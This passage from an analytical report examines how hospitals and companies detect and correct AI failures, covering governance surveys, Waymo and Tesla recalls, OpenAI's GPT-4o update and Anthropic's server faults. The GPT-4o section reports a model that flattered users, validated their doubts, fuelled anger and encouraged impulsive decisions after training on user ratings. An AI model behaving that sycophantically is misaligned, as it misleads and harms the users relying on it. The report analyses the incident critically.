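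The 70% comes from a survey of Healthcare Financial Management Association members, described in Fierce Healthcare's *AI use is common among health systems. Fleshed-out governance is not*. The figure was 41% in 2024. Only half of the respondents said they had enough resources to implement AI tools.

The 29% comes from Black Book Research, a market research company, which surveyed 182 hospital leaders in October and November 2025, according to the Advisory Board (2025). HIT Consultant reports that another 48% of hospitals were still drafting such policies and that 33% had unclear ownership of AI governance. In 37%, records of data inputs and model versions were incomplete, which would make it harder to diagnose a failure or restore an earlier version. Even if the 182 leaders were a random sample, the margin of error on the 29% would be about seven percentage points.

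The two surveys questioned different people, but we would also expect a gap like the one between 70% and 29% because the questions were worded differently. "Any process" is broad enough to include a committee that has met once, whereas an enforced policy on model inventories is specific enough that an auditor could ask to see it.

The Black Book survey also found that 70% of respondents had experienced at least one failed AI pilot because of weak endpoints, poor fit with staff workflow, or gaps in the data. This figure combines possible robustness failures with badly planned projects, so we can't use it to estimate how often a model failed because conditions had changed.

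Evidence about the last step is scarcer. An informatics specialist told Owens and colleagues that their team tracked drift, set thresholds and tried to retrain or redesign models that crossed them. But participants also called their ideal procedures "pie in the sky". *Beyond Model Development in Healthcare AI*, a review of earlier reviews, found little mature evidence on how health systems oversee models in routine care.

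### Generative AI spread faster than the evidence

The latest AHA survey with published results ran from April to October 2025 and had a 55% response rate. *Generative AI adoption is more widespread than predictive AI at US hospitals* (Richwine, Everson and Nong, 2026) analysed answers from 2,203 hospitals and found that 77% used generative AI, more than double the share in 2024, mostly to write notes from recordings of appointments. The paper covers adoption but not monitoring, so the 2024 figures, which concern only predictive models, remain the best national evidence on monitoring.

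Hospitals' experience of testing predictive models may not have carried over to generative AI. Everson and colleagues compared hospitals that already used generative AI in 2024 with those that planned to start within a year. Among these hospitals, those that did all three kinds of evaluation on their predictive models were 12 percentage points less likely to be already using generative AI than those that did only one, after adjustment for other differences. Careful hospitals may have been waiting for better evidence. The American Hospital Association (2026) has since begun asking hospitals whether they use AI agents, which can complete tasks such as scheduling by themselves.

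### Outside hospitals

The three best-known studies of other industries are older, and two of them are about attacks. In 2020, Kumar and colleagues interviewed staff at 28 organisations for *Adversarial Machine Learning – Industry Perspectives*, and 25 of the organisations said they lacked the right tools to secure their machine-learning systems.

Grosse and colleagues surveyed 139 practitioners for *Machine Learning Security in Industry*, published in 2023. Organisations that had been exposed to threats, or thought they were likely targets, tended to have more defences. Such surveys can count only the attacks that people noticed, so a company with no monitoring may report no attacks because it did not detect them.

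*Operationalizing Machine Learning* (Shankar and colleagues, 2022) came closer to showing what happens after a failure. It draws on interviews with 18 engineers who worked on systems such as chatbots, self-driving cars and financial software. These engineers retrained models often, kept old versions to fall back on and took turns being on call. They had the job that Owens and colleagues found missing in hospitals. But Shankar and colleagues had sought out people who keep models running, so the study doesn't show how many companies employ them.

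### Why self-reports mislead

Huang and colleagues warn that people who answer surveys about safety have a reason to make their organisation look careful, and that they may also misremember or interpret the questions differently. Nobody inspected the hospitals to check their answers.

The person answering the survey may also not run the models. The AHA's form usually goes to the chief information officer, yet only 55% of hospitals named a senior executive of that kind among those accountable for evaluation. Many respondents were therefore describing other people's work. Huang and colleagues found that the share of hospitals unsure who had developed their models rose from 1.0% in 2023 to 16.8% in 2024. So many hospitals are unlikely to have lost this information in a year, so the increase probably reflects a change in who filled in the form, or how.

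Missing answers add to the uncertainty. Hospitals that did not respond were more often small, rural and independent. Researchers correct for this by giving more weight to similar hospitals that did respond, but they can't correct for differences they have not measured. For example, hospitals that neglect their models may also be less likely to complete a long questionnaire about them. If the 49% of hospitals that did not respond in 2024 were only as likely to monitor their models as independent hospitals were, the national figure would be about 48% instead of 58%.

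Finally, the share of models a hospital checks is a poor measure of patients' safety. A hospital with ten models could monitor nine that predict missed appointments and billing problems, ignore the one that predicts sepsis, and correctly answer "most". The AHA's 2026 form asks whether hospitals routinely use a sepsis algorithm, but it still asks about evaluation for all predictive models together. It would be more informative to ask when the hospital last tested its sepsis model, what sensitivity it found and what it changed as a result.

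## Case reports: driverless cars and chatbots

Case reports can show what an organisation changed after a failure and whether the change worked, though only for one failure at a time. Surveys seldom cover either. Many case reports come from the recall reports that American vehicle law requires, and chatbot developers have voluntarily published a few similar accounts.

### Waymo and closed freeway lanes

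Other Waymo cars had entered construction zones that spring before the seven drove between the cones in May 2026. On 11 April, one of the company's cars in Phoenix drove past a ramp-closure sign and into a freeway construction zone, and five more such entries followed on 19 April. According to the recall report on NHTSA's website, a company committee began reviewing these events on 20 April. The committee restricted freeway driving until Waymo had made operational changes to help the cars notice and respond to closures.

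Road crews had scheduled the Phoenix work in advance, so Waymo could have known about those closures before its cars arrived. The Bay Area entries may have needed a different correction, because better information about planned closures doesn't help if a car detects the cones and drives between them anyway to avoid another hazard. Elliot Slade, a passenger in one of the Bay Area cars, told reporters that it "started freaking out" as the lanes merged, according to The Washington Times (2026).

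Waymo restricted freeway driving again on 19 May, this time until it had found and dealt with the root causes. On 8 June it decided to recall 3,871 vehicles, all the cars with its fifth-generation driving system that could use freeways without a driver. In the report NHTSA received on 17 June, Waymo promised better software in general terms. The amended version of 2 July describes the remedy. The new software was better at recognising construction zones, gave them more priority over other hazards, and slowed the car when it detected that the car might be in one. Waymo also made it easier for remote staff to help a car that had entered a zone. Slowing down and remote help are useful mainly after a car has entered, so Waymo evidently did not expect to prevent every entry.

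The company began installing the software on 16 June and had updated every car by 29 June. Its cars started returning to freeways on 25 June, just over five weeks after they had left.

The problem came back in the autumn. Rivers (2026), in *Waymo Issues Two Important Safety Recalls On The Same Day*, reports eight incidents in closed freeway lanes between 1 October and 6 November. On 6 November, Waymo updated its software to "reduce exposure to closed freeway lanes", in the words of its second recall filing (quoted in Wilkins, 2026, *Waymo Is Having Difficulty Controlling Its Vehicles*). Three days later, three cars entered lanes closed off with cones. The next day, a Waymo car tried to overtake police who were slowing traffic on another Bay Area freeway, and briefly drove onto the shoulder. Another driver's video of it spread on social media.

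California's Department of Motor Vehicles banned Waymo's driverless cars from the state's freeways starting 11 November. Paoletto (2026), in *California bans Waymo on freeways amid "imminent hazard" warning*, reports that the department cited "recurring incursions" into active construction zones despite Waymo's earlier corrections. Before its cars can return, Waymo must show that they can handle construction zones, emergency scenes and other complex conditions. The company then paused freeway trips in the rest of the country. It had offered them in five of its 13 operating areas, according to Aguilar Prieto (2026), in *Waymo pauses all US freeway operations of its self-driving cars*.

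On 19 November, Waymo filed the second recall (26E086), which covers 4,488 vehicles, apparently its whole driverless fleet. Waymo was still working on a remedy, according to Claims Journal's *Waymo Recalls Self-Driving Cars Over Closed Freeway Lanes, Manual Traffic Control* (2026).

| Correction | What it changed | Next entries that Waymo reported |
|---|---|---|
| Restrictions and operational changes, April | Where cars drove, and how they responded to closures | 18 May |
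| Software update, June | Recognition, priorities and speed | October, at least 14 weeks after cars began to return |
| Software update, 6 November | Exposure to closed lanes | 9 November |
| California ban and national pause, November | No driverless freeway trips | None possible while the pause lasts |

### Incomplete or ineffective?

Even one new entry shows that the June remedy was incomplete, because a car would still drive into a closed lane in some conditions. But the remedy could have prevented most entries. To find out, we would need the number of entries per freeway mile or, better, per closure encountered, before and after the update. Waymo has published neither in its recall filings.

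The raw counts are similar. Waymo listed 13 entries in the 38 days from 11 April to 18 May, and 11 in the 40 days from 1 October to 9 November. Interpreting these counts requires knowing how far the cars drove on freeways in each period.

| Freeway miles in autumn, compared with spring | Change in entries per mile |
|---|---|
| Half as many | Up 69% |
| The same | Down 15% |
| Twice as many | Down 58% |

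Even with the mileage, the comparison would be weak, because the 13 spring entries fell on only three days, and one confusing closure can cause a failure in every car that passes it. If each day involved a single site, the spring total is closer to three independent failures than to 13, and a count of three is compatible with a long-run average between 0.6 and 8.8.

The June recall covered only Waymo's fifth-generation system, while the November recall covered the fifth and sixth. Some of the cars that entered closed lanes in the autumn may therefore have been sixth-generation cars that the June recall didn't cover. A later software release could also have undone some of the June improvements.

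Counting entries also doesn't measure how dangerous each one was. If the June update made cars slow down inside construction zones, the autumn entries may have put workers at less risk than the spring ones did. None of the 24 entries caused a collision or injury. By the reasoning behind the 3/n rule, that record is still compatible with collisions in up to about 12% of entries, and the true upper limit is higher because the entries were not independent.

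The DMV only had to decide whether the remaining danger to road workers was acceptable. Even a remedy that prevented most entries into construction zones could leave too many. The DMV couldn't judge this from Waymo's overall safety record. Rivers notes the company's claim that its cars are involved in 95% fewer serious crashes than human drivers, but construction zones probably account for a small share of all miles, so that average could be correct even if the cars drove badly in them.

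### School buses

In a software release dated 20 August 2025, which reached most of its fleet in mid-September, Waymo changed how its driverless cars predict what other road users will do. According to Waymo's account in NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 25E084* (2025), the change interacted with an existing feature that stopped the cars from blocking buses and other priority vehicles. When a car had stopped for a school bus with flashing red lights, the software sometimes treated it as blocking the bus, and the car drove on.

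Waymo's monitoring detected the first known event on 22 September, when a car slowed to 5 mph and then drove past the bus. In October, engineers looking into a rise in such events found the cause. NHTSA opened an investigation the same month because of a media report about an incident in Atlanta. The agency noted that Waymo's cars were covering about two million miles a week and inferred that similar incidents had likely happened earlier.

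On 30 October, Waymo decided to release a hotfix, an urgent update outside its normal schedule. It installed the hotfix across the whole fleet in stages between 5 and 17 November, finishing eight weeks after the first known event. The company decided on a formal recall on 2 December.

Waymo does not explain in its filing why its tests before the August release missed the problem. A test of the predictions alone could easily have missed it, because the new predictions may have been more accurate on average but still triggered the older feature at the wrong moment. Running the old and new versions through the same recorded encounters with stopped school buses would have been more likely to catch it. Strictly speaking, this was a faulty update rather than a robustness failure, because school buses had not changed.

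Whether the hotfix worked has to be judged by the dates of the violations. On 24 November, an NHTSA official emailed Waymo about 19 violations that the Austin school district had documented, and asked whether the company had stopped driving at the times when children travel to and from school, as the district wanted (Topka, 2025, *School Bus Follow Up Austin*). Five of the 19 happened after Waymo reassured the district about software updates in a letter of 5 November, according to Transport Topics' *3,000 Waymo Taxis Recalled After School Bus Passing Problems*. But the rollout only began on 5 November, so a car that passed a bus on 10 November might still have had the old software.

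Later incidents are harder to explain this way. CBT News' *Waymo issues software recall after 19 illegal school-bus passings in Texas* mentions one on 1 December. The National Transportation Safety Board is investigating others in Austin on 12 and 14 January 2026 (NTSB), by which time every affected car had the hotfix.

In November 2026, NHTSA opened a formal query into whether the remedy was adequate. It covers 2,895 vehicles, and most of the incidents the agency had identified happened after Waymo completed the update, according to Reuters' *US opens probe into 2,895 Waymo vehicles over school bus safety violations* (2026). Bot Mutiny's *NHTSA Says Most Waymo School Bus Incidents It Counted Came After the Software Fix* (2026) points out that the public version of NHTSA's document hides the total, and that Waymo says its cars have had no citations since March. Having no citations is weaker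 evidence than having no incidents, because police can only cite a car that somebody has reported.

The fact that most incidents came after the update is also weaker evidence against the hotfix than it seems. The faulty software was in wide use for about nine weeks before the update was complete, and the query opened about 50 weeks later. If incidents had continued at the same weekly rate, about 85% of them would have come after the update, or slightly fewer allowing for school holidays. If the true share was 60%, for example, the weekly rate fell by about 73%. The hotfix may have removed most of the problem and left another, undiscovered cause.

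### Flooded roads and hand signals

The Waymo car that drove through flood water in April 2026 had detected the water, but its software did not always make the car stop for flooded lanes on faster roads. A system can detect danger and still respond badly, so testing the detector alone is not enough.

Waymo's same-day restriction covered all 3,791 of its driverless vehicles. NHTSA's copy of the recall report describes the restriction as a set of weather-related controls and changes to the cars' maps. Such a restriction depends on knowing where and when a road might flood, and a blocked drain can flood a road with no history of flooding. Waymo called the restriction an interim remedy. On 11 May, NHTSA told the company to file an amended report once it could describe the final remedy.

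The other recall that Waymo filed on 19 November concerned police officers who direct traffic by hand. It followed a collision in which, according to Claims Journal, a car obeyed an officer's directions before something briefly blocked its view of the officer. Waymo had already completed the software update on 6 November. Both this case and the flood case are failures of robustness in the strict sense, because a change in the surroundings led a car to behave dangerously.

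### Tesla's visibility monitor

Tesla's Full Self-Driving (Supervised) is a driver-assistance system, so the driver must watch the road and take over when necessary. It relies entirely on cameras, which work badly in glare, fog or dust. When Tesla began removing radar from its cars in mid-2021, it added software to detect when visibility was too poor for the cameras and warn the driver. The system's safety in these conditions therefore depends on that software working in them too.

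NHTSA's *FSD Collisions in Reduced Roadway Visibility Conditions* (2026) lists nine crashes, one of them fatal. In the crashes the agency reviewed, the system did not detect that its view was impaired, or did not alert the driver until immediately before impact. In each of the further crashes NHTSA found in Tesla's records, the system had lost track of a vehicle ahead or had never detected it.

The fatal crash happened on 28 November 2023. Tesla reported it seven months later, on 27 June 2024, and began developing an update to the monitor the next day. According to Tesla's own analysis, the update might have affected, though not necessarily prevented, three of the nine crashes if the cars had already had it. Because nine crashes is a small sample, this result is compatible with a true share anywhere from about 7% to 70%.

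In March 2026 NHTSA still didn't know when Tesla had released the update or which cars had it, so nobody outside the company could check whether it worked. Waymo could give exact dates and numbers for its fleet because it owns every car, while Tesla's customers own theirs. Tesla had also said that limits in its data and labelling kept it from identifying crashes consistently, which NHTSA believes may have led to under-reporting in some periods.

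A company that can't find all the relevant crashes can't measure how often its monitor fails, and may not know whether an update helps. NHTSA's preliminary evaluation covered an estimated 2.4 million vehicles, and in March 2026 the agency upgraded it to an engineering analysis. This is a robustness failure because the system performs worse when visibility drops, and the safeguard against that also fails.

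### The flattering version of GPT-4o

On 25 April 2025, OpenAI finished releasing an update to GPT-4o, then the main model in ChatGPT. The new version flattered users and agreed with them too readily, a fault that researchers call sycophancy. It could also validate their doubts, fuel their anger and encourage impulsive decisions. Users soon posted examples online. In *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy*, OpenAI (2025) explained what had gone wrong.

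OpenAI had added a new reward to the model's training, based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings of its answers. People tend to prefer answers that agree with them. The company thought that the new reward and other changes had together weakened the main reward signal, which had been keeping sycophancy in check.

Before the release, the model did well in OpenAI's standard tests, and the small group of users who tried it seemed to like it. But none of the tests OpenAI used to decide on a release measured sycophancy. User approval was a poor substitute, because the fault was that the model pleased users too much. Some expert testers had said that the model's behaviour felt slightly off. OpenAI released it anyway because the test results and user feedback were good, and later called this the wrong decision.

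Two days after the release, OpenAI changed the model's standing instructions to limit the damage. The next day it began restoring the previous version, which took about 24 hours. It also promised to test for sycophancy and to let problems with a model's behaviour block a release even when the metrics look good.

Returning to the old version removed the sycophancy that the update had added, but the old version was still sometimes sycophantic. OpenAI's GPT-5 system card, released in August 2025, reported early measurements in which sycophantic answers were 69% less common among free users and 75% less common among paying users than with the latest GPT-4o.

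This was another faulty update. ChatGPT's users were asking the same kinds of question as before, and the previous version handled them better.

### Three faults at Anthropic

In August and early September 2025, users complained that Anthropic's Claude models were giving worse answers. *A postmortem of three recent issues* (Anthropic, 2025) traced the complaints to three overlapping faults in the software and servers that run the models, not in what the models had learned.

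- *Wrong servers.* From 5 August, some requests to Claude Sonnet 4 went to servers set up for much longer documents. At first this involved 0.8% of requests. A routine change on 29 August in how Anthropic spread its traffic made the problem worse, and at the worst hour the share reached 16%.
- *Corrupted text.* A wrong setting on 25 August occasionally made very unlikely words probable, so an answer in English might suddenly contain Thai or Chinese characters.
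- *A compiler bug.* A compiler translates code into instructions for a chip. Anthropic rewrote the code that picks each next word, and this exposed a hidden bug in the compiler that could exclude the most likely word. An earlier workaround had been masking the bug.

Anthropic reversed the faulty setting on 2 September. On 4 September, a month after the first requests were misrouted, it corrected the routing and began withdrawing the rewritten code.

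Anthropic normally runs benchmarks and releases changes to a small group first, but these checks missed the problems users were noticing. One reason it gives is that Claude often recovers from an isolated mistake. Another may be that a fault affecting few requests barely changes the average score. Suppose a model gets 80% of test questions right, and a fault lowers this by ten percentage points on the requests it affects. If it affects 0.8% of requests, the average falls by 0.08 points, and detecting that reliably would take about three million questions for each version. If it affects 16% of requests, the average falls by 1.6 points, and about 7,700 questions would be enough.

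The average also did not show that some users had a much worse experience than others. Once a request had gone to the wrong server, the user's later messages were likely to go there too. Anthropic's privacy rules limited engineers' access to conversations that users had not reported, which made those experiences harder to investigate. The three faults also produced different symptoms at different rates, so the complaints did not point to one cause.

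None of the three was strictly a robustness failure, because Anthropic had changed its own systems while its users' requests stayed the same. The compiler bug comes closest, because it could appear or not depending on details that should not matter, such as which other operations ran before or after, and the same prompt could succeed once and fail the next time.

### The cases compared

| Case | How people noticed | Cause | Speed of correction | Did it hold? | Robustness failure? |
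|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Waymo, closed lanes | Company review; later also police and a video | Poor recognition of closures, wrong priorities, or both | Restrictions a day after the May entries; software from four weeks after | No, 11 more entries | Probably |
| Waymo, school buses | Company monitoring, media and a school district | Update to predictions | Rollout began six weeks after the first known event | Not fully; NHTSA is investigating | No, faulty update |
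| Waymo, floods | One car's encounter with a flooded road | Car slowed for water but did not stop | Restriction the same day | Interim remedy only | Yes |
| Waymo, hand signals | A collision | Car's response when an officer was hidden from view | Update finished before the recall | Too early to tell | Yes |
| Tesla, visibility | Crash reports | Monitor missed poor visibility or warned too late | Work on an update began seven months after the fatal crash | Unknown | Yes |
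| GPT-4o | Users | New training reward and other changes | Two to four days | Yes, but some sycophancy remained | No, faulty update |
| Claude | Users | Routing, a wrong setting and a compiler bug | About one to four weeks | Anthropic reported no recurrence in its account | No, faulty changes to servers and code |

Unlike in the other cases, developers dealing with a faulty update could restore or repair something that had recently worked. Waymo, for example, had no earlier version known to handle closed lanes well, so it had to take its cars off the freeways while it developed one.

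### What case reports leave out

Cases become public for reasons that have little to do with how common they are. A car in a closed lane is easy to film, and a chatbot that praises a terrible idea makes a popular post, but a triage model that gradually misses more patients gives people little to film or post. Waymo appears so often here partly because it operates a large driverless fleet and files detailed reports, so having more recalls than another company doesn't show that its cars are less robust. Successful corrections are also under-represented, since a company that repairs a weakness before anyone else notices may never disclose it.

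Companies also wrote most of these accounts themselves. They have the best access to the evidence, but they have a reason to present the failure as narrow and the remedy as complete. Waymo, for instance, described the May entries without making clear whether its cars failed to recognise the construction zones or recognised them and drove in anyway. These faults would need different corrections, and an outsider can't tell which one the June software was mainly meant to repair. Outside evidence sometimes changes our understanding of a failure, as the Austin school district's own count of violations did. No comparable outsider could check OpenAI's or Anthropic's explanation against the company's internal records.

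The most serious gap is the missing denominators, without which even an honest account can't show how robust a system is. Waymo linked 12 citations between 25 September and 14 November 2025 to the school-bus fault. At two million miles a week, that is about 0.8 per million miles, but most of those miles had no school bus in them. The useful figure would be the share of stopped school buses that the cars passed illegally. The 11 autumn entries into closed lanes also lack a denominator. The error rate would be about one in 900 if Waymo's cars met 10,000 closures in that time, but one in nine if they met 100.
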